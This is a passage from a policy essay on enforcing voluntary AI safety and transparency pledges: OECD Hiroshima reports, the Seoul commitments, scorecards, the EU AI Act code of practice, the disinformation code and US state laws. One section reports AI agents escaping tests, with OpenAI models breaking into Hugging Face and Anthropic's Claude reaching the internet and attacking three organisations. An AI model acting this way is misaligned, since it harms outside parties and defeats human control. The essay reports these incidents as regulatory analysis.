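- The company turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
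- It has not completed the questionnaire in over a year.
- It does not respond in time to a request for a further submission.
- It has acted out of line with its report, or has supplied information that was not true to the best of its knowledge.

The last ground covers accuracy and conduct as well as filing, so it is broader than the Global Compact's reporting rule. But the OECD doesn't have to act on it, and nobody has the job of comparing a company's conduct with its report. An outsider would have to spot and publicise a contradiction, and the OECD would then have to remove a company that the G7 governments had been glad to recruit. The chance of both steps happening, which was p in the Harrow Dyes example, looks low here.

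The OECD may request supporting information that it doesn't publish. This could help it check accuracy, because it could question a doubtful answer without forcing a company to make trade secrets public, but the rules don't require it to ask.

Under the same rules, a listing neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. In a later notice above its list of reports, the OECD adds that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content of submissions before publishing them. A customer who reads the notice can therefore conclude from a listing only that the company filled in a form. These disclaimers protect readers from trusting the logo too much, but they also lower the value of the one thing the OECD can withhold.

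### Almost eighteen months between annual reports

The OECD's list gives each report a publication date and a quarter. At the end of November 2026, it showed the following for some of the best-known companies.

| Company | First report | Next report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 (third quarter) |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 (third quarter) |
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 (second quarter) |
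| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | None |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral | None | None |

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each have annual reports dated 535 days apart, but the 2025 dates seem to record when the companies submitted, and the 2026 date evidently records when the OECD published. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is timed at 9.16 in the evening, and OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) followed nine minutes later, when the first reports were due. The OECD did not publish that first batch until early May, according to Bogen and colleagues. The later date, 2 October 2026, appears on 31 reports, which suggests that the OECD had been collecting them and published them together.

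The OECD gives only the quarter for 2026 submissions. If that is the quarter in which a company submitted, OpenAI and Microsoft submitted in July or later, at least two and a half months after their year ended. Anthropic could have submitted in early April, within the year, or as late as the end of June.

The companies had an excuse, because the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire. It launched the new version on 28 May 2026, six weeks after the April filers' year had ended, and encouraged organisations to report by 1 September so that their answers could feed into its next review. A company that waited for the new form was arguably doing what the OECD wanted. In announcing the new version, the OECD (2026) also "invited" organisations to report, although under its rules they "must" do so every year.

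These lists don't show whether the OECD has ever removed anyone. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records 25 reports from the first round. By the end of November 2026, 16 of those organisations had filed again, apparently including Google. The other nine, among them Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, had gone more than a year without a new report, and their old ones were still on display. The OECD may still be enforcing its rule, because an archive of reports can include companies that no longer have the Brand. But its pages on the framework have no register of removals like the Global Compact's, and a company dropped from the Brand page without an announcement would suffer little embarrassment.

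### Promises to send a report

When the OECD launched the new questionnaire, it named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of November 2026, 20 of them (36%) had a 2026 report on the list. The 35 without one included Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank. Mistral's pledge is notable because Mistral is France's leading AI developer and the launch took place in Paris, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting under the French presidency.

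These companies haven't broken a rule, since the pledge had no deadline, only encouragement to file by September. Some may have sent reports that the OECD has yet to publish. Still, the pledge was a weak guide to who would file. About 15 of the 35 reports published in October and November came from organisations the OECD had not named in May, including Anthropic and Hitachi.

The number of reports rose from 25 in the first round to 35 in the second, although the penalty for not reporting had not changed. The new version was simpler, especially for small firms, and it received publicity from a G7 ministerial meeting. Either could explain the increase better than the threat of delisting, which companies had little reason to fear after none were visibly removed in the spring of 2026.

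Delisting also does not affect a company that never joined. Neither Meta nor xAI has filed a report. Chinese developers cannot join, because the OECD admits only organisations from its member countries, from members of the Global Partnership on AI, or from countries that have adopted its AI principles.

### Answers that nobody can contradict

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most companies did not make clear which of the procedures they described were already in use and which were only planned. Few gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether a procedure worked.

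Part of the problem was the questionnaire, which had many questions of the form "Does your organization do X?" that encourage a yes. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny could have written the most, but instead referred readers to documents on their own websites. A company can edit those pages later, so readers may be unable to find out what it originally claimed.

OpenAI's first report contains answers of both kinds. OpenAI wrote that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release. An outsider could hardly prove that false, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. When asked whether it used incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI answered only "yes". But it also wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on its GPT-4o model before launch, which any of those testers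 could contradict.

The rule about conduct that contradicts a report is effective only against claims of the second kind. A company can therefore reduce its risk of losing the listing by writing vaguely, without lying. In the Harrow model, vague wording lowers p.

Companies have reasons to write a good report. Bogen and colleagues found that the exercise could help a company identify gaps in its own safety procedures and agree on who was responsible for what. A report might also win over business customers, regulators or recruits. But a company with better practices than its rivals gains little if readers can't compare the reports, and one with worse practices has a reason to keep them hard to compare. Unravelling, in which good firms disclose until only the worst stay silent, depends on a figure that readers can use to rank firms.

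Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed such a system, which would have ranked or scored the reports. They interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese and four American, and heard objections. Self-interest may explain some of the resistance, but a single score would also have compared very different businesses. The current list includes OpenAI, a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. The new questionnaire partly solves this problem by separating companies that develop models from those that build applications or use them.

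Such a varied membership also makes the Brand less informative, even if every member is honest. Its audience is also small. About half the survey's respondents, all of whom work on AI, had heard of the framework but had no detailed knowledge of it. Customers probably know even less about it, which means few can be choosing a supplier because it displays the logo.

### No list to be struck from

Companies had even less to lose under the promises they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Their commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and labeling AI-generated content. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no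 system for monitoring compliance and left office in January 2025.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned each of 30 phrases from the eight commitments into a yes-or-no test. For instance, one commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams". A company passed if its public documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every test, giving 480 scores each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

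The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, though half of them passed automatically because they made no models that produce audio or images. Those that make such models averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure. Companies averaged 34% on offering rewards for reporting flaws, which is surprising because a company that offers such rewards normally wants people to know about them.

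The scores measure how well companies documented their compliance, which is closer to measuring filing than conduct. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. A pass can be just as misleading. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

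The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. To find out, researchers would need scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such a pledge publish a report after six months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

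### A deadline without a penalty

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave 16 companies until the next AI summit, in France, to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Each framework had to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a risk reached that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk down. The text has no procedure for deciding whether a company has kept its word and no rule for removing one that hasn't.

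Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and the South Korean company Naver followed that June. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in early February 2025, around the 10 February deadline, though xAI's was a draft. This timing suggests that a public deadline can get companies to publish even with no penalty for missing it, at least if they expect journalists to check.

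| Original signatories | Position in December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Framework published |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents, but no framework for severe risks from advanced models |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No framework |

This count combines two lists from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies that had not published a safety policy and describes what IBM and Samsung had offered instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the companies that had published one by that December. Four more companies had joined the pledge by then, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had published.

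Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a technology watchdog group, released grades for all 16. The highest was a B-, which went to Anthropic, and six got an F. The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had published something. It also found the risk thresholds vague throughout. Apart from the factual question of whether a framework exists, these assessments are one campaign group's opinion.

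The criticism had little effect on the companies that had published nothing. None of the six original signatories without a framework in February had produced one by December. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Both still counted as signatories sixteen months after missing the deadline.

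Some published frameworks also lacked things the company had promised to include. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting its development. Cohere's had neither. Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

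Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. A company that rewrites its framework and gives its reasons can therefore claim to have followed the procedure, even if it has dropped the part that would have constrained it most. Its critics can reply that the promise not to deploy a model with unmanageable risks still stands, but nobody has the authority to settle the argument.

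The same problem arose in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, labelled experimental, without the usual document describing its safety tests. It published a short one in April, which critics found thin, and added detail later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

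The commitments require companies to report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations and to be open about how they manage risks. But they don't require a report to appear before a model's release, or within a certain number of weeks after it. Google could therefore treat a late report as a kept promise, while the parliamentarians could argue that a safety report is of little use once the public has the model. A rule like the one medical journals use, with a date that anyone can check, would have removed most of the ambiguity.

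### Do scorecards move companies?

Because companies have so little to lose under the pledges, outside groups have tried to make them care by grading them. The best evidence that grading can work comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points of disclosure, from the sources of their training data to how people use their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and reviews the first two.

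In 2023 the researchers relied on what ten companies had already made public, and the average score was 37. For the 2024 edition they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average rose to 58, and companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. The companies probably would not have published all this then if nobody had asked, so the index seems to have increased disclosure.

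The average then fell to 40.7 in 2025, with Mistral losing 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The fall exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the researchers had rewritten many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

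The index scores companies even if they don't prepare a report. In 2025 Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not prepare one, so the researchers gathered what information they could, with some help from AI agents, and scored that. Anthropic still finished in the middle group, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI came last with an average of 15. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, but they may have been more open to begin with.

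The AI Safety Index covers more of a company's conduct and relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also sent a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

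Not answering the survey counts only slightly against a company, because the survey is one of ten headings in one of the six areas. If the experts gave every heading in that area equal weight, dropping from the best mark to the worst on the survey would lower the overall score by about 0.07 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI scored 0.65 and the company above it, Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.87, so answering would not have closed the gap. The effect may be larger than this, because the experts choose their own weights and an unanswered question can leave a company without evidence in another area. But a company with something embarrassing to disclose would usually lose less by not answering than by disclosing it.

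The survey can still produce more useful answers than the Hiroshima questionnaire. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. That statement is precise and unfavorable to OpenAI. Critics can use it, and it would become false if OpenAI later adopted such a requirement.

The index was lenient about the Hiroshima reports. Its edition based on evidence up to 3 June 2026 credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a "substantive submission", citing their reports from April 2025. Those reports were by then more than a year old, which is grounds for delisting under the OECD's own rules. As an outside scorecard, the index could have penalised lateness, but it recorded only whether a company had ever filed.

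Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies and that participation showed "that they care". Participation has improved since the early editions. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and answering the survey is a form of filing a report. Four of the five companies that answered it for the July 2026 edition had also weakened their promises to pause. The index may have slowed that retreat, but it did not prevent it.

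Companies can also dismiss a grade by attacking the grader. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their models openly, because it gives no credit for the safety controls that customers add. Axios pointed out that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

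A scorecard may work best by giving other people information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older ranking of technology and telecommunications companies. The research drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and found that the ranking helped campaigners by giving them clear and newsworthy information. The effect on a company then depends on whether the people it needs listen to those campaigners.

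In the 2025 transparency index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand to know how a supplier trained its model before they sign a contract, whereas most people who use a chatbot never ask. Smaller developers may also have fewer secrets that a rival would want. If demanding customers are the main reason for the high scores, a developer has more to fear from a buyer who insists on a report than from a poor grade or the loss of a logo.

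## What changes when a law stands behind a voluntary AI code?

A regulator has more power than a customer to demand a report, because it can fine a company that refuses or lies. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control.

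The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to find another way to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

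Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. Chinese developers were also missing from the list of signatories in February 2026, according to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

The law seems to have attracted some companies and put off others. Mistral never published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit, yet it signed the European code. Meta published a framework after Seoul but wouldn't sign the European code, which a regulator would use to judge it.

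It is unclear whether the European Commission has ever removed a signatory. Its list had 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight little-known organisations, including Accexible and Lawise, were no longer on it, and one new name had appeared. The list doesn't include reasons for the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they didn't develop general-purpose models.

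### What signing brings

| | Company that signed | Company that did not sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties under the AI Act | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Proof of compliance | Keeping to the code | Its own measures, which it must report and justify |
| Supervision | Focuses on whether it keeps to the code | May include more questions and more requests to test its models |
| Fines | The Commission must take its commitments under the code into account | It has no such commitments to count |

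The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that companies that have not signed the code carry out a "gap analysis", comparing their own measures with those in the code. So a company that refuses to sign may still have to study the code in detail.

A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time. If Anthropic withdrew, it would lose the simpler way of proving compliance with the AI Act but would still have to comply. A company removed from the Hiroshima list has no further duty to report. In the Harrow Dyes model, the AI Act works like the fine that still applies to a firm after it leaves the scheme. A developer can avoid the Act's duties only by keeping its models off the European market.

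The code sets no fines of its own, and the European Commission describes how a company can withdraw but gives no procedure for expelling one. A signatory that breaks the code may still be able to prove that it met the Act's requirements some other way. If it can't, it faces the Act's penalties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that keeping to the code may reduce a fine, so a company that breaks it also risks losing that reduction.

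Even this threat was suspended until August 2026. The European Commission promised that, for the code's first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### The powers behind the code

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from developers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market.

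The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission can impose these fines on developers for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" as well as for ignoring a request. Unlike in most voluntary schemes, sending the AI Office a false answer therefore carries the same legal risk as sending nothing.

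The office still has to detect false statements. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. But Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and says even fewer outside experts are qualified to test those models. He cites a report by the group Pour Demain that called for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

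The office also prefers to talk first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not sufficient. Tallberg found that the EU likewise offers member states help before imposing penalties.

### The first questions to developers

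The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered the security, outside testing and monitoring of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

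The duty to publish those summaries had applied for a year by then, but the office could not yet enforce it. Some of the companies may not have had to comply yet, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 for models released before August 2025. Still, the number of missing summaries suggests that a legal duty alone doesn't get every company to report. Now that fines are possible, the number of the 30 that publish a summary will be better evidence of what enforcement adds.

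In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

### OpenAI and Anthropic under scrutiny

The first serious test of these powers involves two companies that signed the whole code. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

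The Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for details in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies. It had opened no formal case and imposed no fine.

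The Commission may not have the power to punish them over these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both happened during tests. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have disputed that reading. If they are right, the law may not cover some of developers' most dangerous work.

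The case also raises Kaplow and Shavell's problem, because both companies had made the incidents public themselves. If disclosing an incident brings the same fine as having a journalist expose it, the next company has a reason to keep quiet. The Act allows a milder response. If a company under scrutiny offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The Commission could instead fine a company that had hidden an incident, which would preserve the advantage of disclosure.

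### Self-reports under the disinformation code

The EU has already turned one voluntary code into part of a legal regime. In 2018 Google, Facebook, Twitter and others agreed to a code of practice on disinformation. Critics called it vague and complained that nobody checked the platforms' claims. A stronger version in 2022 had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and required the largest platforms to report their progress every six months on a common template.

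*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the 859 pages of first reports under the new version. Two researchers independently graded the answer on each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors settled disagreements. The average was 1.9. Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0.

Some data were missing or unreliable for 64% of the measures that called for figures. Many written answers described a policy without explaining how the company carried it out. When asked about tools to improve media literacy, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote of its warning labels that "we know this program is working" but offered little evidence. A scheme that checked only whether reports were filed would still have given every platform full marks.

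These grades measure how well the platforms answered the questions, not how much disinformation they removed. They are still stronger evidence than a campaign group's overall impression, because the common template let the researchers ask every company the same questions.

### Twitter leaves, but the law still applies

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. Its only report under the 2022 version had many empty sections, and Mündges and Park concluded that the company had little intention of keeping its promises.

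Three months later, duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest services. Within months, according to Christoph, the Commission opened a case against X over suspected failures in content moderation, transparency reporting and interface design. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act. It opened another investigation in January 2026 after Grok, X's AI tool, produced sexualised images of people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

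X was free to leave the code, and none of these actions punished it for doing so. But leaving didn't protect X from the law, whereas Canada escaped a formal finding of failure by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Even with a law in force, X paid nothing until two and a half years after it left the code.

### When auditors arrived, platforms promised less

In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the disinformation code as an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Since 1 July 2025 independent auditors have had to check every year whether the largest platforms keep their commitments. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark for judging whether a platform has done enough about the risks it creates. A platform still chooses which measures to accept, but it may have to show that its alternatives work as well as the measures it rejects.

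Before the change took effect, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would take. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these with the 2022 lists. Across 11 services, the average number of measures fell 31%, from 77 to 53.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
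| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |

Support for fact-checkers fell the most, by 64%. LinkedIn dropped all its fact-checking measures, saying they were out of proportion to its risks, although it had rated election-related risks as high in its own risk assessment.

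LinkedIn gave direct evidence that the audits contributed to its withdrawal from several measures meant to help users, such as promoting media literacy. It cited "auditing challenges" and complained that the terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code's reporting requirements made the code easier to audit than the law itself.

But the audits can't explain the whole decline. Facebook also faced them, but gave up far fewer measures than LinkedIn. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they dropped their commitments on political advertising because they no longer accepted such ads. The political climate had also changed. In January 2025, two weeks before the Commission published the new lists, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

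Platforms had not been keeping some of the promises they abandoned. EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organisations, said that platforms that had ignored commitments for years were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. For example, a platform that had promised 100 measures and carried out 50 could reduce its promises to 60 after audits began and carry out the same 50. Its list of promises would be much more accurate, but its conduct would not have changed.

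A count of promises doesn't show what the platforms stopped doing, which is the real damage. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) found that the promised transparency had largely not materialised and that fact-checkers had no access to the governance systems they were supposed to support.

### How American law can enforce a promise

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but an older rule against misleading consumers can apply to voluntary pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), published four days after the first companies made their pledges at the White House, argued that the FTC's power covered those pledges.

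The FTC has used it against companies that said they followed other voluntary rules. Several had falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes that let American firms receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to protect it. Although joining was optional, falsely claiming to comply was illegal. The FTC has also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own principles.

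If an AI developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one without outside testing, the FTC could argue that the claim misled customers. The FTC considers the overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so cautious wording in the small print may not protect the developer.

Deception law is a limited backstop. It covers what a company tells consumers, so it may not cover a promise that only regulators and researchers read. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order and can seek fines only if the company breaks it. The law also does little about companies that stay silent. A developer that never mentions outside testing has deceived nobody, so it faces less legal risk than a rival that promised testing and fell short.

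### State laws on frontier AI

Some states have gone further and require the largest developers to make promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

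SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its published framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may rewrite its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

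New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028. Neither state can have fined anyone under these laws yet.

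The fines are small compared with Europe's. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, while the European maximum is about 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might cost more than the fine. But a large developer with a strong commercial reason to break its framework could easily afford a single penalty.

### Better reports or smaller promises?

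Supporters of a legal backstop argue that readers can trust a report more when the company risks a fine for lying in it. The reasoning is sound, since a fine gives the company more to lose by lying, but there is little direct evidence yet. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its practices matched the European code. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, but one company's description of its own practices shows only that it reported, not that the report was accurate. Christoph says that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission open cases, but he gives no figures on how their reports or conduct changed.

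The evidence that firms promise less is stronger, because there is a count of commitments from before and after the law backed the disinformation code, and one company gave auditing as a reason for promising less. xAI signed only one chapter of three, which fits the same pattern. By July 2026, six months after California began to penalise developers for breaking their frameworks, four leading developers had retreated from their promises to pause. The law may have made them more careful about what they promised, but competition with rivals explains the retreat at least as well.

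The claim that legal liability makes reports vaguer has less support. The platforms' reports were already vague in 2023, when the code was purely voluntary, and nobody seems to have graded later reports in the same way. Vague wording also becomes riskier once an auditor or a court can decide what it means. LinkedIn dropped promises because it considered them too vague to audit, and under American deception law a company can be liable for the impression its words create. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer a short, precise promise to a long, vague one, which would also make the promise easier for outsiders to check.

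When developers promise less, the harm depends on what the law requires regardless of their promises. In Europe, a developer that drops a chapter of the code must still meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act. California law prescribes the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is too much, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with.

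## Which penalties would be credible against AI developers?

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue. But a heavier penalty would also fail if nobody could detect the breach or no official was willing to act. The cases from wildlife trade, carbon trading, medical publishing and finance suggest that a threat works best under five conditions.

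- Someone can see the breach. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety report, but few outsiders can tell whether it skipped a test.
- The developer values what it would lose. Afghanistan has gone without legal trade in listed wildlife since 2013 and still hasn't filed its reports. A developer could do without a logo at least as easily.
- The enforcer controls what it withholds, and the developer can't get it elsewhere. Researchers whom the leading medical journals would have turned away could publish unregistered trials in other journals.
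- The enforcer will bear the cost of acting against a leading firm. European public banks lent money for Azerbaijan's pipeline after the country left the transparency initiative, because Europe wanted the gas. Governments want advanced AI too.
- The penalty ends when the developer repairs the fault. The Kyoto panel let countries trade again once they had fixed their accounts. A developer that expects to stay shut out whatever it does has no reason to fix anything.

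Weakness in one condition can undo strength in the others. Suppose a penalty would deprive a developer of benefits worth 10, but the developer can replace 7 of that elsewhere, so it would lose only 3. If the chance of a penalty is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6. The developer then gains by breaking any promise if doing so is worth more than 0.6 to it.

The table applies the conditions to seven possible levers. The entries are judgements, and the cases behind them follow.

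| Lever | What the enforcer can see | Value to the developer | Substitutes | Willingness to act | Does repair end it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public listing | Missing reports | Small | The developer's own website | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Government contracts | Contract terms and test results | Moderate | Private customers | Shown in 2026 | If officials choose |
| Market access | Whatever the law lets it demand | Large | Other countries | Shown in 2026, but disputed | Partly, in 2026 |
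| Chips and cloud | How much computing a customer buys | Very large | Few | States yes, suppliers doubtful | If the rule is about conduct |
| Insurance | Application forms and claims | Moderate | The developer's own money | Yes, to avoid losses | Usually at renewal |
| Investors | Public statements and leaks | Large | Other investors | If they expect to lose money | If trust returns |
| Staff | Work inside the company | Large | New recruits | Some, at personal cost | Seldom, once they have left |

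### Listings and government contracts

Current pledges rely mostly on public listing, the weakest means of enforcement. The OECD can drop a developer from its Hiroshima list, but its public pages show no removals.

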